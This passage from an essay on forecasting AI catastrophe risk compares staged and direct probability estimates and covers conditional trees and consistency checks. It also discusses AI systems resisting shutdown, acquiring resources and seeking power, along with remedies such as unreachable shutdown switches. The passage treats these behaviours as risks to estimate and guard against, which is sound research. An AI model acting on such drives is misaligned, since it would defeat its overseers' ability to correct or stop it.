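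His clearest example is the prediction about the lottery, the lightning and the shark. He adds that even its parts aren't quite independent. If you won the lottery as predicted, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction has uncanny foresight.

Suppose you give the lottery win a chance of 1 in 10 million, the lightning and shark 1 in a quadrillion, and the speaker's foresight 1 in a billion. After the win, the probability of foresight rises to about 1%, and so does the probability of the lightning and shark. The whole prediction therefore had a chance of about 1 in a billion from the start, which is ten trillion times the product of the separate estimates for the two events. Both figures are too small to change what anyone would do, but the example shows that steps can be connected through the person who lists them. In Carlsmith's more ordinary case, a chief executive's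 very specific plan for a company deserves more credence than an outsider's forecast of the same events, because the executive can push for each step.

Soares agrees that arguments differ in this way. He doubts that people can make their later conditional probabilities extreme enough, and he saw no sign that Carlsmith had done so. He thought his own 77% was probably a bit low for the same reason. But a forecaster who expects every staged estimate to be too low can always find a reason to raise it.

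Yudkowsky goes further and advises people not to reason in stages. Carlsmith had already answered in his report that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do require many things. The marble experiments support him, because people who directly estimated the chance of two events both happening guessed too high. Yudkowsky himself uses stages when he divides the market's 74% for Trump into 90% and 80%, but he starts from a total he trusts and works backward to the steps. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no total that deserves as much trust.

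Counting an argument's stated premises doesn't show how many must be true together for the conclusion to hold, either. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and finds that 76% of the conclusions depend on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left unstated about 40% of definitional premises, a category that would include a claim about what counts as "power". Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 supporting premises, more than optimistic or neutral ones. But a supporting premise can be an extra reason instead of a required step, so the higher count doesn't make the pessimistic conclusions less probable.

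### Self-protection and resource acquisition

These rules differ on whether a forecaster may multiply a probability for self-protection by one for resource acquisition. Yudkowsky's would forbid it. Soares's would allow it, provided that the second probability is close to 1 whenever the first drive makes the second almost certain. Under Carlsmith's, it would depend on whether the doubts about the two drives are separate.

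One test is whether learning that advanced AI systems resist being shut down would change your view of whether they will take resources. If it would hardly change your view, the two drives should be separate premises. If it would settle the question, one premise is enough. For current models, Petrova and Burden's finding that self-preservation varies almost independently of a model's general tendency to misbehave is a tentative reason to keep the drives separate. The same test favours splitting Thorstad's three claims, since evidence that power is useful does little to show how far a system will go to get it.

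Splitting the premise also makes it possible to estimate how much each remedy would help, which a merged premise does not. A shutdown switch that a system can't reach guards against self-protection, while spending limits and restricted accounts guard against resource acquisition. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the related point that a safety technique is especially valuable if it fails in different circumstances from the others. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 10% if they always fail together, but 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently.

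When one cause produces both drives, Carlsmith advises making that cause a separate premise and adding a branch for futures without it, as with the exceptional campaigner. Suppose there is a 40% chance that advanced systems will pursue their goals with dangerous single-mindedness. If they do, self-protection and resource acquisition each have a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, independently. If they don't, each has a 5% chance. Either drive alone is enough to cause catastrophe, so the total risk is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.0975, or about 36%. The table shows how different remedies would change this risk.

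| Remedy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Make self-protection harmless | 23% |
| Halve the chance of single-mindedness | 23% |
| Both | 14% |

A forecaster who gave a single merged premise 36% would have the right total but couldn't work out the other rows. One who gave each drive 23% and treated them as independent would get a total of 41%, which is too high. If catastrophe required both drives, the same mistake would give 5% instead of 10%. Merging is therefore fine for someone who wants only the total and can judge it well. Splitting is worth the trouble when new evidence or a remedy would affect one drive more than the other.

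Naming the cause takes work, and it helps only if the forecaster names the right one. If both drives come from careless training, a premise about single-mindedness will leave much of the connection between them out of the calculation.

### Choosing questions with conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has a more systematic way to decide what to split on. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, usually at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 or 2050, that would change this estimate a lot.

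The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose 13 questions, including two from forecasting websites, for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question.

They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much an answer would reduce someone's uncertainty on average. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

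H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is one half. If E is extinction and C is the event in the question, the share of uncertainty that the answer removes is

1 − [P(C) × H(P(E|C)) + P(not-C) × H(P(E|not-C))] / H(P(E)).

Suppose your probability of extinction is 10%. One event has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise your estimate to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happens would remove about 4.5% of your uncertainty on average. Another event would raise your estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so learning whether it happens would remove only about 2.4%. The first event is therefore a more useful place to split the argument, even though the second could change your estimate more.

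The table gives the average share of uncertainty removed by four of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction are judged feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
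| No highly capable AI system appears to be aligned, by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at about 17%. The two groups would learn most from different questions, so there may be no single best way to split the argument for everyone. The figures are rough, since only four to six experts answered each question and one person's answer could dominate an average.

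The question about seeking power is itself a merged premise, because any one of several behaviours is enough, including acquiring substantial resources, self-copying, manipulating people and seizing weapons. McCaslin and colleagues explain that joining conditions with "or" is useful when one strong signal would miss too many relevant cases, while "and" can combine several weak signals into a stronger one. The "or" works well here if a forecaster would react similarly to each behaviour. But a forecaster who would be alarmed by an AI system seizing weapons and not by one copying itself has to give a single answer for both.

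A merged question can combine events that should move the estimate in opposite directions. A reader commenting on the institute's summary of the study asked why experts thought extinction more likely after a warning event, when a scare might make people take the danger seriously. The institute replied that the sample was tiny and that the question concerned AI systems restricting people's lives. In another of its projects, a group that included many of the same experts expected a lower risk after warning events that killed many people or did great damage. The premise "there will be a warning" would cover both kinds of event without distinguishing them.

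To build a full tree, seven of the superforecasters considered four questions together. They estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and the risk of extinction in each. These combinations cover every future, including those in which none of the four events happens, so adding up the results leaves out no route to extinction. The forecasters gave a 2.8% chance to a future in which extinction-level pathogens are feasible and AI has also killed over a million people without an effective response. They put the risk of extinction in that future at 6.2%, compared with 0.94% overall. That future therefore contributed less than a fifth of the total risk, and an argument that multiplied only along that branch would have missed the rest.

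The 0.94% is nearly four times the main survey's 0.25%, but this isn't good evidence that splitting raises estimates. Several months passed between the surveys, and two people had raised their overall estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes could bring the average for seven people only to about 0.8%, so some of the rise probably comes from the researchers averaging the probabilities of the combinations separately from the risks within them.

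One answer from the main survey shows how this can inflate a total. A forecaster gave the event in the table's first row a 0.5% chance, but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The group's average chance for that event was 16%. Multiplying that average by this forecaster's 10% gives a 1.6% risk from that event alone, 16 times the forecaster's own total.

Trees also take a lot of work. Four questions produce 16 combinations and six would produce 64, which is partly why McCaslin and colleagues asked only the superforecasters to do this exercise. Forecasters often gave inconsistent answers at first, so McCaslin and colleagues checked that P(E) was greater than P(E|C) × P(C) and asked them to revise their answers if it wasn't. This catches the conjunction fallacy but not the weak updating that worries Soares. If someone gives extinction a 1% chance and an event a 20%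 chance, they pass the check with any probability of extinction given the event that is below 5%, including an unchanged 1%.

The method also favours questions with middling probabilities. The interviewers asked for events that were at least 10% likely, and the question writers adjusted thresholds or removed conditions when an answer looked too predictable. This helps to find informative questions, but anyone who treated several of them as required steps and multiplied their probabilities would get a low total partly because of how the researchers chose them. The public can forecast ten of the questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a project on the forecasting website Metaculus. The earliest dates in the main survey are in 2030, when the institute could ask the same forecasters whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted.

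### Checking one version against another

An easier check is to estimate the probability of catastrophe directly and then again from its parts. The forecaster should make the direct estimate before seeing the list of steps. Comparing the two can reveal inconsistencies. In Kaufman's example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China is inconsistent unless they think that any war would be against both.

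When your direct estimate differs from the product of your steps, it helps to work out how much the steps' probabilities would have to change to match it. Suppose your direct estimate is 20% and your six steps multiply to 5%. If the steps are equally likely, each has a probability of about 61% and would need about 76% to match the direct estimate. You can then ask which steps should be higher. If you can't defend raising any of them and can't think of another route to catastrophe, the direct estimate is probably too high.

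This check requires only one extra question, but people can defeat it by adjusting one estimate until it matches the other. Even without such adjustment, a match may only show that the same optimism or pessimism affected both estimates.

Soares's check is to split survival into conditions, as well as splitting catastrophe into premises. Carlsmith's catastrophe premises multiply to 5%, and Soares's three illustrative survival conditions multiply to 22.5%. That leaves 72.5% of the probability in futures that neither list describes. The forecaster then has to decide how dangerous those futures are, and much of the disagreement may be about that. The check requires a second argument as careful as the first, and it can leave a very wide range of risk estimates. Carlsmith also found it hard to say what it means to be, for example, 60% sure that survival requires all three conditions when he already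 gives humanity some chance of surviving without them.

Adding a separate term for omitted routes makes the total complete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does this by writing the existential risk as

P(E and C) + P(E and not-C),

where E is now any of three existential outcomes and C is a specified catastrophe caused by AI. The second term includes futures in which people gradually and permanently lose power without any such catastrophe. It takes one line to write, but its value may be little more than a guess.

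Kaufman's estimate for cryonics shows how such guesses can accumulate. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Even a 10% chance of an unnamed problem at each of five steps gives a 41% chance of at least one. In a later version, Kaufman removed steps he thought were very likely to succeed. He also cut most of the probability he had given to "other" problems, because discussing the list with people had made him more confident that it was complete.
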